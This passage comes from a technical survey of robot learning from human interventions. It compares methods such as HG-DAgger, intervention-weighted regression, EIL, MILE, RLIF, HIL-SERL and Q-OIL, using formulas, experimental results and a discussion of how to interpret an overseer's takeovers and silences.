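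Most movements in these tasks tolerate small errors, but a few "bottlenecks", such as getting the pod into its slot, do not. People tended to take over as the robot reached a bottleneck and hand back control once it was through. The researchers therefore interpret a takeover as a sign that this part of the task is important, rather than as disapproval of what the robot was doing.

Their method, intervention-weighted regression, sorts the data into human steps and robot steps and takes half of each training batch from each set. This amounts to sampling from

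q(s, a) ∝ w · ρ_I(s, a) + ρ_R(s, a)

where ρ_I and ρ_R are the distributions of states and actions in the human and robot data, and w is the number of robot steps divided by the number of human steps. If the robot acted for 9,000 steps and the human for 1,000, each human step counts nine times as much. The policy then learns by ordinary behavioural cloning.

Training a robot to copy some of its old behaviour as well as the corrections keeps it reaching the situations where corrections are available. A policy trained only on corrections may behave quite differently in the next round and make new mistakes where nobody has corrected it.

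| Success rate after three rounds | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations instead | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Human and robot data, without reweighting | 74.7% | – |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 87.3% | 87.5% |

One person supervised the threading and three supervised the coffee machine. The success rates are somewhat inflated for every method, because each training run counts only its best saved policy. The comparison between methods is more convincing, since Mandlekar and colleagues also applied intervention-weighted regression to the data that HG-DAgger had collected. Success rose from 75.3% to 87.3% on threading and from 69.6% to 85.6% on the coffee machine, so HG-DAgger had collected good data but had not made full use of them.

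However, reweighting does not solve the counterexample. If the learner goes left in s₀ and needs rescuing in s₁, the data now contain the learner's left turn as well as the overseer's. Intervention-weighted regression copies both, so it still trains the learner to enter the bad state, even though it gives the correction more weight than the mistake.

*Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a robot clothes-folding competition, goes further. It gives corrections the most weight and the learner's ordinary actions a low weight, which it reduces to zero over the five seconds before each takeover. In the counterexample, this would remove the left turn in s₀ from the data, but it still wouldn't give the learner any reason to go right.

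There is some direct evidence that the last moments before a correction are harmful to copy. In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) taught a robot to flip books upright on a shelf. Training worked best when they sampled the moments just after the start of a correction four times as often as the rest. When they also sampled the moments just before a correction more often, the robot succeeded less often.

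Results are mixed on whether to also train on the stretches where the human didn't intervene. In *Pixel-UMI*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to fold a cardboard box and hang up a jacket. After two rounds of corrections, policies trained on complete runs got 79.8% of the way through the tasks on average, against 69.8% for policies trained only on the human-controlled parts. After one round, the gap was three points. But Smith and colleagues found in their BlenDAgger experiments that including uncorrected stretches made their real robot worse. They replaced those stretches with the original demonstrations. They suspect the robot's own behaviour was too poor to copy, whereas Liu and colleagues had kept only runs that ended in success. Copying the learner's own actions probably helps only when those actions are decent, and equal sampling doesn't account for their quality.

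### When control never changes hands

Even a clean takeover can produce bad data. When a person takes control of a robot arm that is pressing on something, they rarely match the arm's force straight away, so the arm lurches and the lurch is recorded as part of the correction. Xu and colleagues avoid this by leaving the policy running while the person pushes on a handle attached to the arm. The person can feel how the policy is moving the arm and add only the adjustment it needs. A second, smaller policy then learns these adjustments. With 50 corrected runs per task, its success rate was higher than that of the same kind of policy trained on full takeovers, by 45 percentage points at flipping books and 30 points at fitting a belt around two pulleys.

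BlenDAgger does the mixing in software. Smith and colleagues compared it with HG-DAgger on five tasks, using 20 test runs per real task and 100 per simulated task.

| Final success rate | HG-DAgger | BlenDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Scooping almonds (real) | 15% | 50% |
| Stowing a can in a cupboard (real) | 40% | 70% |
| Preparing coffee (simulated) | 19% | 27% |
| Thawing food in a microwave (simulated) | 5% | 12% |
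| Picking and placing (simulated) | about 90% | about 90% |

The amount and force of the researchers' interventions did not differ reliably between the two methods, so the blending is the most likely cause of the gains. On average, the policy supplied half of each command during their corrections. The movements at the start and end of corrections were 57% smoother, even though HG-DAgger also applied some smoothing at the start.

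Exactly how the commands are blended seems to matter less for learning. On the coffee task after three rounds, HG-DAgger succeeded 5% of the time, a fixed half-and-half blend 15%, and the full method 27%. Training on the human's part of each command, instead of the blend the robot carried out, gave a 23% success rate.

The choice of method does affect how quickly the robot responds to the person. With the full method, the robot typically took 0.20 seconds to move roughly as the person wanted, compared with 0.15 seconds for a takeover. With the fixed blend it took 1.15 seconds, a delay that could be dangerous in a car heading for a wall.

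Fourteen novices also tried both methods. With blending, they finished tasks faster and spent less time intervening, but they didn't report a lower workload. For almond scooping, the success rate of policies trained on the novices' full takeovers fell to zero, while policies trained on their blended corrections improved.

Blending makes the overseer's judgement harder to infer from an intervention, because control never passes completely from the learner to the overseer. The person still chooses when to start pushing, so the start of a push can stand in for the moment of takeover. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the person marked it by pressing a key on the handle. But a push may be weaker evidence of disapproval than a takeover, because someone who nudges the arm in the direction it is already going may only want it to move faster.

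On the other hand, a blended system has both the human's action and the policy's at every step, so it can measure how far they disagree. Li and colleagues do this at the start of a takeover, with the cost

C = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two actions when one treats them as vectors. The cost is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. This worked better than a fixed cost for every takeover, which would also penalise a learner that was already doing the right thing by the time of a late takeover.

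BlenDAgger computes the same cosine but uses it only to divide control. Its training does not treat the disagreement as a sign that the policy's action was bad. Like HG-DAgger, it therefore trains its policy only on the demonstration, even though the cosine provides a more detailed evaluation than the time of a takeover.

Xu and colleagues treat the moments when nobody pushes on the handle as approval of the robot's action. They label those moments as corrections of size zero, which trains the second policy to leave that action unchanged.

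## What can the learner infer when nobody intervenes?

HG-DAgger discards the steps on which the learner was in control, while intervention-weighted regression copies them as if the learner had acted correctly. When an overseer doesn't intervene, the learner's action was often tolerable, but not necessarily what the overseer would have done. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) based Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) on this weaker interpretation. Their later paper on the small car develops it in full.

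### The good-enough region

EIL assumes that the overseer has in mind a set G of acceptable state-action pairs, called the good-enough region. While the learner stays inside G, the overseer does not intervene, even if they would have steered differently. As soon as the learner leaves G, the overseer takes over and steers back into it. HG-DAgger's permitted set contains only states, whereas G also depends on the action. For example, a metre from a wall, driving straight may be inside G while turning towards the wall is outside it.

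The learner then tries to minimise

P(its state and action are outside G) + λ · P(its action differs from the overseer's during a correction)

where λ sets the balance between the two. HG-DAgger works only on the second term. Spencer and colleagues argue that a learner can master the first one fairly cheaply. To act optimally everywhere, it would need the overseer's advice everywhere, but to act acceptably it only has to find the boundary of G.

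### Three constraints on one score

The learner gives each available action a cost score Q(s, a) and takes the action with the lowest score. The scores only have to put actions on the correct side of a threshold B and, during corrections, in the correct order. Q isn't a true value function, because there is no reward and the score doesn't have to add up future costs.

| Data | Steps | Constraint | Loss |
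|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerated | The learner's steps until shortly before a takeover | Q(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
| Bad | The learner's last steps before a takeover and, optionally, the first steps of the correction | Q(s, a) > B | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
| Corrected | All of the overseer's steps | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ | Sum over a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) |

The most direct approach would be to count violated constraints and minimise the count. But a count doesn't change when a score moves slightly in the right direction, so it gives training nothing to follow. EIL uses hinge losses instead, which are zero while a constraint holds and grow in proportion to the violation. With B at zero, a tolerated action with a score of 0.4 adds a loss of 0.4, and training pushes its score down. A bad action with a score of −0.3 adds 0.3, and training pushes its score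 up. The combined objective is

total loss = tolerated loss + bad loss + λ · corrected loss

The car used λ = 1. A very large λ would drown out the first two terms and turn EIL into HG-DAgger.

A step can be both bad and corrected without contradiction, because at the start of a correction every action can score above B while the overseer's action still scores lowest. EIL can therefore learn how to leave a bad state and also how to avoid entering it, which breaks the tie in the counterexample to copying recoveries.

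Each round has the same shape as in DAgger, except that the new steps go into three datasets instead of one.

### How many steps before a takeover count as bad?

Separating tolerated steps from bad ones requires guessing when the trouble began. If the bad stretch is too short, the car's approach to the wall counts as tolerated, and if it is too long, ordinary driving counts as bad.

Spencer and colleagues base the number on the small car's planning distance because it usually covers much more time than a person needs to react. A robot that plans less far ahead, or a slower overseer, would need a different number. They expect poor choices of this number to lower EIL's performance gradually to HG-DAgger's level, but in a later driving benchmark with late takeovers, EIL did considerably worse than HG-DAgger.

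Later systems often leave a gap between the "good" and "bad" labels. Zhu and colleagues tried bad stretches of 5 and 30 steps when they tested EIL. Treating all 30 steps as bad worked poorly, and so did treating every step outside the bad stretch as good, presumably because the 30 steps contained a mixture. They settled on counting only steps outside the 30-step window as good. *ValueFormer* (2026), which trains a model to detect robot failures, starts the bad label 1.5 seconds before a takeover and leaves the period from 5 to 1.5 seconds before the takeover out of its good-or-bad training.

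*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* revises more of the driving before a long intervention than before a short one. Its algorithm adjusts a car's speed along a known route, and it extends each pedal press backwards by half the distance the car covered during the press, up to a limit of three seconds.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee for EIL reuses DAgger's no-regret argument with a different loss. After N rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

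expected loss in the situations it creates itself ≤ ε_N + γ_N

Here ε_N is again the loss of the best single policy in hindsight, and γ_N is the average regret. The argument works for any convex loss, so it applies to parts of the objective as well as the whole. It covers learning from emergency stops alone if we keep only the tolerated and bad losses. If we keep only the corrected loss, it covers HG-DAgger's copying of recoveries but not the rest of that method.

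The bound applies to the labels, which may not match the overseer's judgment. If the overseer looks away while the car scrapes along a wall, those steps go into the tolerated data, and a low loss then means the learner rates scraping as acceptable. As with DAgger, ε_N also stays high if the score function is too simple to separate good actions from bad ones.

All three hinge losses as published are also zero when every action in every state scores exactly B, even though such scores give the learner no reason to prefer one action to another. A low loss therefore doesn't by itself imply few interventions. Requiring scores to clear the threshold by some margin, as hinge losses commonly do, would rule out this solution.

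### The small car at the corner

The car's score function was a weighted sum of a few features of each candidate manoeuvre, such as its curvature, its distance from the nearest obstacle and whether it crossed a boundary. Every method began with the same very bad weights and one full demonstration. Training then ran for 24 rounds of up to 70 steps, and each round started from roughly the same place before a sharp right turn.

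| | Human steps until no collisions | Total steps until no collisions | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Not reached in 1,680 | Not reached in 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

On the real car, HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with 88 fewer human steps than EIL and half as much driving, and it kept slightly further from obstacles. EIL's steering was 38% less jerky, where jerkiness measures how quickly the steering angle changes. Learning from the times when nobody intervened therefore made the steering smoother but did not make the car safe any sooner.

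Spencer and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because HG-DAgger learns mostly from the overseer's jerky recoveries, whereas EIL also learns from the smooth stretches that the overseer let pass and learns to avoid the swerves that led to takeovers. The experiment doesn't show which of these two additions matters more, because EIL used both at once. It also involved a single corner and an overseer who had trained to intervene very consistently.

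In simulation, EIL beat every alternative on both human steps and total steps, but the conditions suited it unusually well. The simulated overseer scored actions with the same kind of weighted sum as the learner and intervened exactly when the score crossed a fixed limit.

### Strict, lax and inconsistent overseers

Spencer and colleagues varied the overseer's strictness by trying five fixed limits, and compared the learners after 200 steps. Learners did best under moderately strict overseers. The strictest overseers stepped in so early that the learner rarely made mistakes or reached unfamiliar states, so it needed more human steps to learn the same amount. The most lax overseers hardly ever stepped in, which left the learner with few corrections and little sign that anything was wrong.

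What the learner can infer from silence depends on where the overseer sets the limit for intervening. An action that a very strict overseer lets pass is close to ideal, while one that a very lax overseer lets pass may be bad but not disastrous, yet EIL gives both the same label.

Another experiment used a car-racing game where the learner saw a shrunken image of the track. The overseer was a neural network that often gave very different scores to similar-looking situations, so it failed to intervene in some bad states and took over in some good ones. EIL and HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger at first but then plateaued. HG-DAgger doesn't learn from steps where the overseer didn't intervene, so wrongly approved steps can't be the only reason for the plateau. Erratic takeovers also affect which corrections the learner receives.

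Ordinary people may well be this inconsistent. *Improving Driver Satisfaction* cites earlier research in which drivers on their commutes regularly intervened at a few curves but not at similar ones. For this reason, its algorithm changes the car's speed only near the places where the driver intervened and does not generalise to other curves. If a driver doesn't intervene at one curve, that is poor evidence that they would accept the same behaviour at another.

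### Intervening as a choice

EIL classifies behaviour as either acceptable or unacceptable. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) instead treats an intervention as a choice that becomes more likely as the stakes rise. In its example, a robot moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop. A person will probably stop the robot because they expect it to knock the jar over. If the jar is plastic, they may expect the same thing but not intervene, because knocking it over matters less.

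Three things decide the matter in their model: the action the person would take, what they expect the robot to do, and the effort of stepping in. The person has to rely on an expectation because a robot normally acts without announcing its next movement. This expectation is their mental model of the robot, written π̂. If the person would take action a in state s, then

P(intervene) = Φ(Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a′) − c)

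Q is a value function, so higher is better, unlike EIL's cost score. The average is over the actions a′ that the person expects from the robot, and c is the effort. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. A model of this form is called a probit model. With c = 3, the person intervenes about 2% of the time when their own action is better by 1, half the time when it is better by 3, and 98% of the time when it is better by 5.

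The robot doesn't know Q, but the model can do without it. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the person is a slightly noisy expert who chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). The difference in value between two actions then equals the difference in their log probabilities:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = log π_h(a | s) − log π_h(a′ | s)

where π_h is the person's policy. A difference of 3 means that the person is about 20 times as likely to choose one action as the other. This substitution turns the chance of an intervention into a formula that contains only policies, and the robot can train on it without a reward.

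MILE uses two neural networks. One estimates the person's policy and later controls the robot. The other estimates the mental model, and the robot discards it after training. In tasks with continuous actions, the joint loss is

J = λJ₁ + (1 − λ)J₂

J₁ measures how badly the two networks together predict whether the person intervened at each step. J₂ is the behavioural cloning loss on the person's corrections. Korkmaz and Bıyık give them equal weight.

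In MILE, silence affects the policy through J₁. On a step without an intervention, training lowers the predicted chance of one, which it can do by making the policy rate the expected robot action almost as highly as its top-rated action. On a step with an intervention, training pushes the two ratings apart. MILE therefore treats silence as acceptance of what the person expected the robot to do, whereas EIL treats it as acceptance of what the robot did, which the person may not have expected.

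### How well MILE works

Korkmaz and Bıyık first tested MILE on a simulated lunar lander and three simulated robot-arm tasks. After a single round of training, it did best or tied for best on all four. On two of the arm tasks, they also ran 20 rounds of one episode each. MILE matched the simulated expert within ten rounds and then surpassed it, while most of the alternatives fell short. The simulated expert used MILE's own formula to decide when to intervene, so these results mainly show what the method can do when its assumptions hold. The competing methods also lacked the full demonstrations they normally start with. When the researchers supplied demonstrations on one task, the imitation methods became competitive, though they levelled off at around the expert's success rate.

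A better test used a real robot arm, which had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole with very little clearance. The initial policy couldn't do it. A person supervised three attempts in each of six rounds. MILE reached an 80% success rate after four rounds, or twelve supervised attempts, while the other imitation methods barely improved.

The researchers then had ten people supervise the same task to test the model of when people intervene. The participants intervened about 30–40% of the time. MILE predicted when they would intervene better than a rule that always guessed "no intervention", and better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds with no model of why people intervene. So the model's structure seems to capture something real about people's decisions, at least for one task and a small group of young adults.

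Korkmaz and Bıyık set the effort c by hand, so it doesn't measure anyone's actual reluctance to intervene. It ranges from 3 for the lander to 150 for pressing a button, mainly because log probabilities have different scales in different tasks. They also assume that the person predicts the robot accurately and decides from the current state alone. But Teegavarapu and colleagues found that real takeovers seem to follow stalled progress more than single bad actions, and *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) predicted takeovers better from several features of a robot's motion than from one measure of optimality.

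### How much is a silence worth?

An invented example shows how much the learner can infer when nobody intervenes. Suppose a learner takes 2,000 actions, of which 10% are bad. An attentive overseer stops 90% of the bad actions and, by mistake or out of caution, 5% of the good ones. A distracted overseer stops the same percentages while watching, but watches only half the time.

| | Bad actions | Good actions | Share that are bad |
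|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive overseer intervenes | 180 | 90 | 67% |
| Attentive overseer does not | 20 | 1,710 | 1.2% |
| Distracted overseer intervenes | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Distracted overseer does not | 110 | 1,755 | 5.9% |

In general, Bayes' rule gives

P(bad | silence) = b(1 − wd) / [b(1 − wd) + (1 − b)(1 − wf)]

where b is the share of actions that are bad, w is the share of the time the overseer watches, and d and f are the shares of bad and good actions that a watching overseer stops.

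Distraction leaves takeovers as reliable as before, because it removes good and bad ones in the same proportion. It mainly makes silence weaker evidence that an action was good. The tolerated data contain 20 bad actions with the attentive overseer and 110 with the distracted one. If nobody watches, w is zero, and the chance that an action is bad given silence stays at its initial 10%.

More silence does not necessarily make up for this, because people tend to be distracted for whole stretches. If the learner repeats the same action in the same state five times and nobody intervenes, the chance that the action is bad falls to about 0.6%, provided the distracted overseer's attention comes and goes independently each time. If the overseer watched either all five times or none of them, the chance stays at 5.9%, the same as after a single silence. After twenty silences it rises to 7.6%, because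 an overseer who was watching would probably have stopped even a good action once by then, so a silence that long is mostly evidence that nobody was watching.

Takeovers also become weaker evidence of bad actions as the learner improves. If only 1% of actions are bad and the attentive overseer still stops 5% of the good ones, just 15% of takeovers follow a bad action. EIL would then label a lot of good driving as bad. A real overseer might stop good actions less often as the learner improves, but Zhu and colleagues point out that growing trust also delays takeovers, which makes silence less informative.

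Distraction is only one reason for silence besides approval, and other reasons distort the data differently:

- An indifferent overseer doesn't mind which of several actions the learner takes. EIL's label is then correct, but it can't show which action is best. As *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* stresses, avoiding interventions need not pin down a single solution to the task.
- An uncertain overseer may wait to see whether the learner recovers. Silence is then a postponed judgement, and leaving a gap before each takeover removes some of the mislabelled steps. It doesn't help when the learner recovers by luck and no takeover follows.
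- An overseer who finds it tiring to step in will let small faults pass. The silence still rules out serious ones, which is roughly what MILE's c expresses.

### When silence means disapproval

All of this assumes that silence is at least weakly favourable. With other kinds of feedback, it can be the opposite. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, had people teach a simulated dog to chase away rats that appeared from different directions. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. In 227 training sessions with volunteers, the researchers found four strategies:

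| Strategy | Usual response to a correct action | Usual response to a wrong action | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | Reward | Nothing | 125 |
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 |
| Punishment-focused | Nothing | Punishment | 6 |
| Inactive | Nothing | Nothing | 3 |

More than half the time, doing nothing was a sign that the dog had got it wrong. Many of the volunteers were dog trainers, who often favour treats over punishment. Among paid online workers, 446 of 519 sessions balanced reward and punishment, so a lack of feedback was mostly uninformative. Punishment-focused sessions were rare in both groups.

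Loftin and colleagues describe a strategy with two numbers. μ₊ is the probability that a trainer stays silent after an action they think correct, and μ₋ is the probability that they stay silent after one they think wrong. If the trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, then

P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

For a reward-focused trainer with μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, silence follows 14% of correct actions and 86% of wrong ones. Swapping the two values of μ swaps these percentages, so silence becomes evidence that the action was correct.

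The I-SABL algorithm learns what a trainer's silence means during training. Once explicit rewards and punishments have made the right action clear in some situations, it checks whether silence there tended to follow right or wrong actions, then uses the answer to interpret silence in other situations. In a study with volunteers, I-SABL learned a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version that ignored silence. In tests with simulated trainers in a grid world, wrong assumptions about silence made learning worse.

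| Average steps to identify the task | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Learner told the right strategy | 65 | 51 |
| Learner that infers the strategy | 69 | 76 |
| Learner that ignores silence | 153 | 191 |
| Learner that assumes the opposite strategy | Usually failed | Usually failed |

An overseer who can only take over is effectively punishment-focused, because they have no way to give praise. This makes EIL's interpretation of silence more reasonable than it would be for the dog, but it also forces people to teach in a way that few of them choose. The meaning of silence can also change within a session. One of the volunteers ignored the dog's early mistakes because it was new to the task, then began punishing them once it had "learned" what to do. If an overseer made similar allowances for a beginner, EIL would keep the tolerated mistakes and train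 on them in every later round.

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested the favourable reading of silence in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*. They asked 26 people to judge recorded games of Pac-Man by pressing one key for a correct move and another for a bad one. The teachers were silent about 30% of the time. A learner that counted silence as "good" did better than one that counted it as "bad", even when the experimenters had told the teachers that silence would mean the move could have been better.

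This could mean that people tend to be silent when they are content, whatever their instructions. But the recorded moves came from the experimenters' own play and were much better than random. When the researchers dropped the teachers' judgements and marked every move "good", the learner also did better than when they marked every move "bad". Some of the benefit of counting silence as approval may therefore come from most of the recorded moves being decent. A learner's own moves are much less likely to be mostly decent at the start of its training.

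## Should an intervention be scored as bad, good or neither?

EIL and MILE learn from when the overseer takes over and when they don't, without using any reward. But reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, needs a number for every step. Suppose a car turns towards a wall and the overseer takes the wheel and steers away. An algorithm called RLIF gives the car's turn towards the wall a score of −1, while another called Q-OIL gives the overseer's steering a bonus. These scores don't contradict each other because they apply to different actions.

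Both algorithms train a critic, or learned value function, Q(s, a). Each training step moves an estimate towards

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the learner's current policy would choose there. Using one estimate to improve another like this is known as bootstrapping. It carries a reward back to the steps that came before it, so it largely determines which actions get the credit or blame for a takeover. Because a′ comes from the learner's policy even when a person was in control, a rescue should raise the value of the preceding mistake only if the learner could have carried out the rescue itself.

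### Penalising the step before a takeover

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, start from the observation that it is often easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision is right to intervene, even if the braking is a poor example to copy. RLIF, short for "reinforcement learning from intervention feedback", therefore learns from the decision to intervene:

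1. Start with a few recorded runs and give every step in them a reward of 0.
2. Let the learner act until the overseer intervenes. Give the learner's last action before the takeover a reward of −1, and every other step 0.
3. Let the overseer control the robot for a few steps if they want to, and then hand back control.
4. Add all the steps to the dataset, train the policy on it by reinforcement learning, and repeat from step 2.

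The training algorithm has to be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions someone else chose. Each takeover also has to count only once, at its start. If every step under human control counted as a new intervention, training would penalise the overseer's own steering.

With these rewards, Q(s, a) predicts future takeovers, and nearer ones count for more. An action can therefore get a low value even if it isn't the last one before a takeover. If it always leads to a takeover thirty steps later and γ is 0.99, its value is about −0.74. If other runs pass through the same states without any takeover, the critic can learn that the early steps were harmless. EIL needs someone to decide in advance how many steps before a takeover count as bad, whereas RLIF's critic can learn this from enough varied data.

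Luo and colleagues tested the idea on a six-by-six grid, small enough to compute the values exactly. The learner found the best route from start to goal without seeing the task's reward. Its value function differed from the true one, as expected, because it measured only takeovers.

### Weak drivers with good judgement

For larger simulations, Luo and colleagues built overseers that act with one policy, π_exp, and judge with a separate value function, Q_ref. Such an overseer can recognise bad driving without being able to drive well. It intervenes with probability β if

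Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ

and with probability 1 − β otherwise. Here π is the learner's policy and δ is how much worse than the overseer's own action the learner's may be before the overseer objects. With β at 0.95, the overseer misses 5% of the bad actions and interrupts 5% of the acceptable ones.

The tasks were rotating a pen with a robotic hand and making two simulated robots, a walker and a hopper, move forward. The percentage after each task in the table is the score of the overseer's own policy, where 100 is roughly the score of a very good policy. With random timing, the overseer takes over regardless of what the learner is doing.

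| Task and overseer's own level | RLIF | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger | HG-DAgger, random timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 | 74 |
| Pen, 40% | 81 | 34 | 60 | 29 |
| Pen, 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walker, 110% | 109 | 107 | 54 | 113 |
| Walker, 70% | 100 | 76 | 45 | 70 |
| Walker, 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 | 20 |
| Hopper, 110% | 109 | 94 | 80 | 87 |
| Hopper, 40% | 108 | 104 | 41 | 43 |
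| Hopper, 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 | 24 |

RLIF's advantage is largest with weak overseers. On the hopper task, with an overseer that managed only 15%, RLIF reached 108 and HG-DAgger reached 25. HG-DAgger copies the overseer's corrections, so poor corrections limit its performance. RLIF can still learn from an overseer who judges well but acts badly.

The random-timing results mostly support this explanation. With the 20% walker overseer, random timing cut RLIF's score from 103 to 19. But RLIF with random timing still scored 107 with the best walker overseer and 104 with the 40% hopper overseer, so a high score doesn't by itself show that the learner used the overseer's judgement. These scores probably stayed high because even a randomly timed −1 is given to the learner's own actions, while the overseer's actions and the initial recordings keep their zeros. This pushes the learner towards behaviour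 like that in the recordings, which came from expert policies, so RLIF with random timing may work as a form of imitation.

The comparison with HG-DAgger is also slightly uneven. HG-DAgger's overseer intervened when the learner's action differed enough from its own, without consulting Q_ref. With the best walker overseer, HG-DAgger scored 54 under this rule but 113 with random takeovers, which left the overseer in control about 85% of the time. Some of RLIF's lead therefore comes from when its overseer intervened rather than from its learning method.

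Another test on the walker varied the quality of the judgement. With the 20% overseer, RLIF's score dropped from 103 to 67 when Q_ref came from a mediocre policy, and to 34 when it came from a very poor one. Even with the best overseer, the score fell from 109 to 79 with the worst Q_ref, though those runs varied widely.

Luo and colleagues then had a person supervise a real robot arm that worked directly from camera images to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. Training began with five imperfect demonstrations, and the robot reached a 100% success rate within six rounds, or about 20 minutes including resets. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate after seven rounds. Real takeovers can evidently carry enough information for RLIF to work, at least on short tasks. Each attempt lasted no more than five seconds, or 50 steps, which limits how long before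 a takeover its cause could have occurred.

### What RLIF's guarantee assumes

Let V* be the expected total task reward of the best possible policy, V_exp that of the overseer's own policy, and V_ref that of the reference policy behind the overseer's judgement. Luo and colleagues prove that

V* − V_RLIF ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

RLIF's policy can therefore fall short of the best policy by as much as the better of the overseer's two policies does, plus an allowance for what the overseer tolerates. ε is how often the learner departs from the overseer's policy or the reference policy, whichever is more often, in the states the learner reaches. Their corresponding bound for DAgger is

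V* − V_DAgger ≤ V* − V_exp + δε/(1 − γ)

For example, suppose the best policy earns 100, the overseer earns 40 when acting, and the reference policy earns 90. If δ is 1, ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the allowance is 10. RLIF can then fall short of the best policy by at most 20, and DAgger by at most 70. These are upper limits, so DAgger could still do better than RLIF on a particular task.

The proof assumes that:

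- β is above one half, so the overseer intervenes more often on bad actions than on acceptable ones. Mistakes in either direction are fine as long as this holds.
- The decision to intervene depends only on the current state and the learner's action.
- The overseer's own policy and the reference policy would both pass the overseer's test.
- The learner finds a policy that earns the most intervention reward possible.

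The overseer in the proof is also more demanding than the simulated overseers in the experiments. It objects whenever the learner's action falls more than δ short of what the reference policy would do. The simulated overseers compared the learner's action only with their own, so a weak overseer could let a bad action pass if its own would have been just as bad. The guarantee therefore doesn't explain the high scores with weak overseers.

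The best-known danger of training a learner only to avoid takeovers is that it may learn to do nothing. This demanding overseer also rules that out, because standing still loses value compared with the reference policy and the overseer would keep intervening. A real person might leave a parked car alone. The assumption about the current state and action is doubtful, as it is in MILE, because takeovers tend to follow stalled progress.

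### Storing corrections without scoring them

A different group led by the same first author did not score takeovers. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe HIL-SERL, a system that gets its reward from the task. Before training, they collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on these examples then uses the camera images to assign a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise.

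In HIL-SERL, a takeover affects only how often training uses the data. The method keeps one dataset of demonstrations and another of experience from training, and draws each training batch equally from the two. The learner's own steps go only into the second dataset, but corrections go into both, so training samples them more often. Intervention-weighted regression also gives corrections extra weight, but it trains the policy to imitate them. HIL-SERL uses them as examples of what an action leads to, and its critic can rate a clumsy correction below an action the robot discovers later.

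Successful interventions can still distort the critic's values. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly giving long corrections that end in success, especially early in training, because the critic then overestimates values and training can become unstable. Bootstrapping is meant to use the value of the learner's next action, but early on the critic's training data for those states contain few of the learner's actions and many of the human's. Its estimates of how well the learner would do may therefore reflect successes that depended on help. Luo and colleagues found that the robot improves faster when the operator makes specific corrections and otherwise leaves it to explore.

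HIL-SERL learned to insert memory sticks into a computer, assemble furniture and fit a timing belt with two arms. It succeeded in every test trial on every task, usually after 1 to 2.5 hours of training, though the timing belt took six hours. Imitation learning had an average success rate of 49.7%, ranging from 2% on the timing belt to 95% on clipping a cable. HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6 for imitation learning.

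For most tasks, the imitation baseline was HG-DAgger with the same number of training episodes and roughly as many interventions. But HG-DAgger did not use the success classifier, so the performance gap mainly reflects the benefit of practising with a reward. Another experiment isolates the effect of the corrections by removing them and supplying 200 demonstrations, about ten times the usual number.

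| Success rate | With corrections | Without corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory stick | 100% | 48% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 100% | 0% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 100% | 100% |

Corrections were essential for the dashboard task but unnecessary for the flipping task, a quick movement that leaves little time to intervene. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot failed at all three tasks.

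### Giving the overseer's steps a bonus

When the reward arrives only at the end of a task, a critic can take a long time to learn that a correction was useful. Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, speeds this up by adding a bonus b to the reward for each step the person controls. The bonus encourages the learner to explore near the corrections without treating them as the best possible actions.

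The obvious way to do this is to add the bonus to the ordinary reward and train a single critic. Bootstrapping then carries the bonus back to the states before the takeover, and the learner's mistake starts to look valuable because it leads to a correction. Q-OIL prevents this with two critics, which learn towards different targets:

task critic: r + γQ_task(s′, a′)

optimistic critic: r + bonus + γQ_task(s′, a′)

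The bonus is b if the person was in control and 0 otherwise. The optimistic critic guides the policy, but both critics take the value of the next state from the task critic, which is trained without the bonus. The bonus therefore affects the choice between actions at the correction but doesn't propagate to earlier steps. The policy also imitates the corrections slightly, through a behavioural cloning term with a weight of 0.1.

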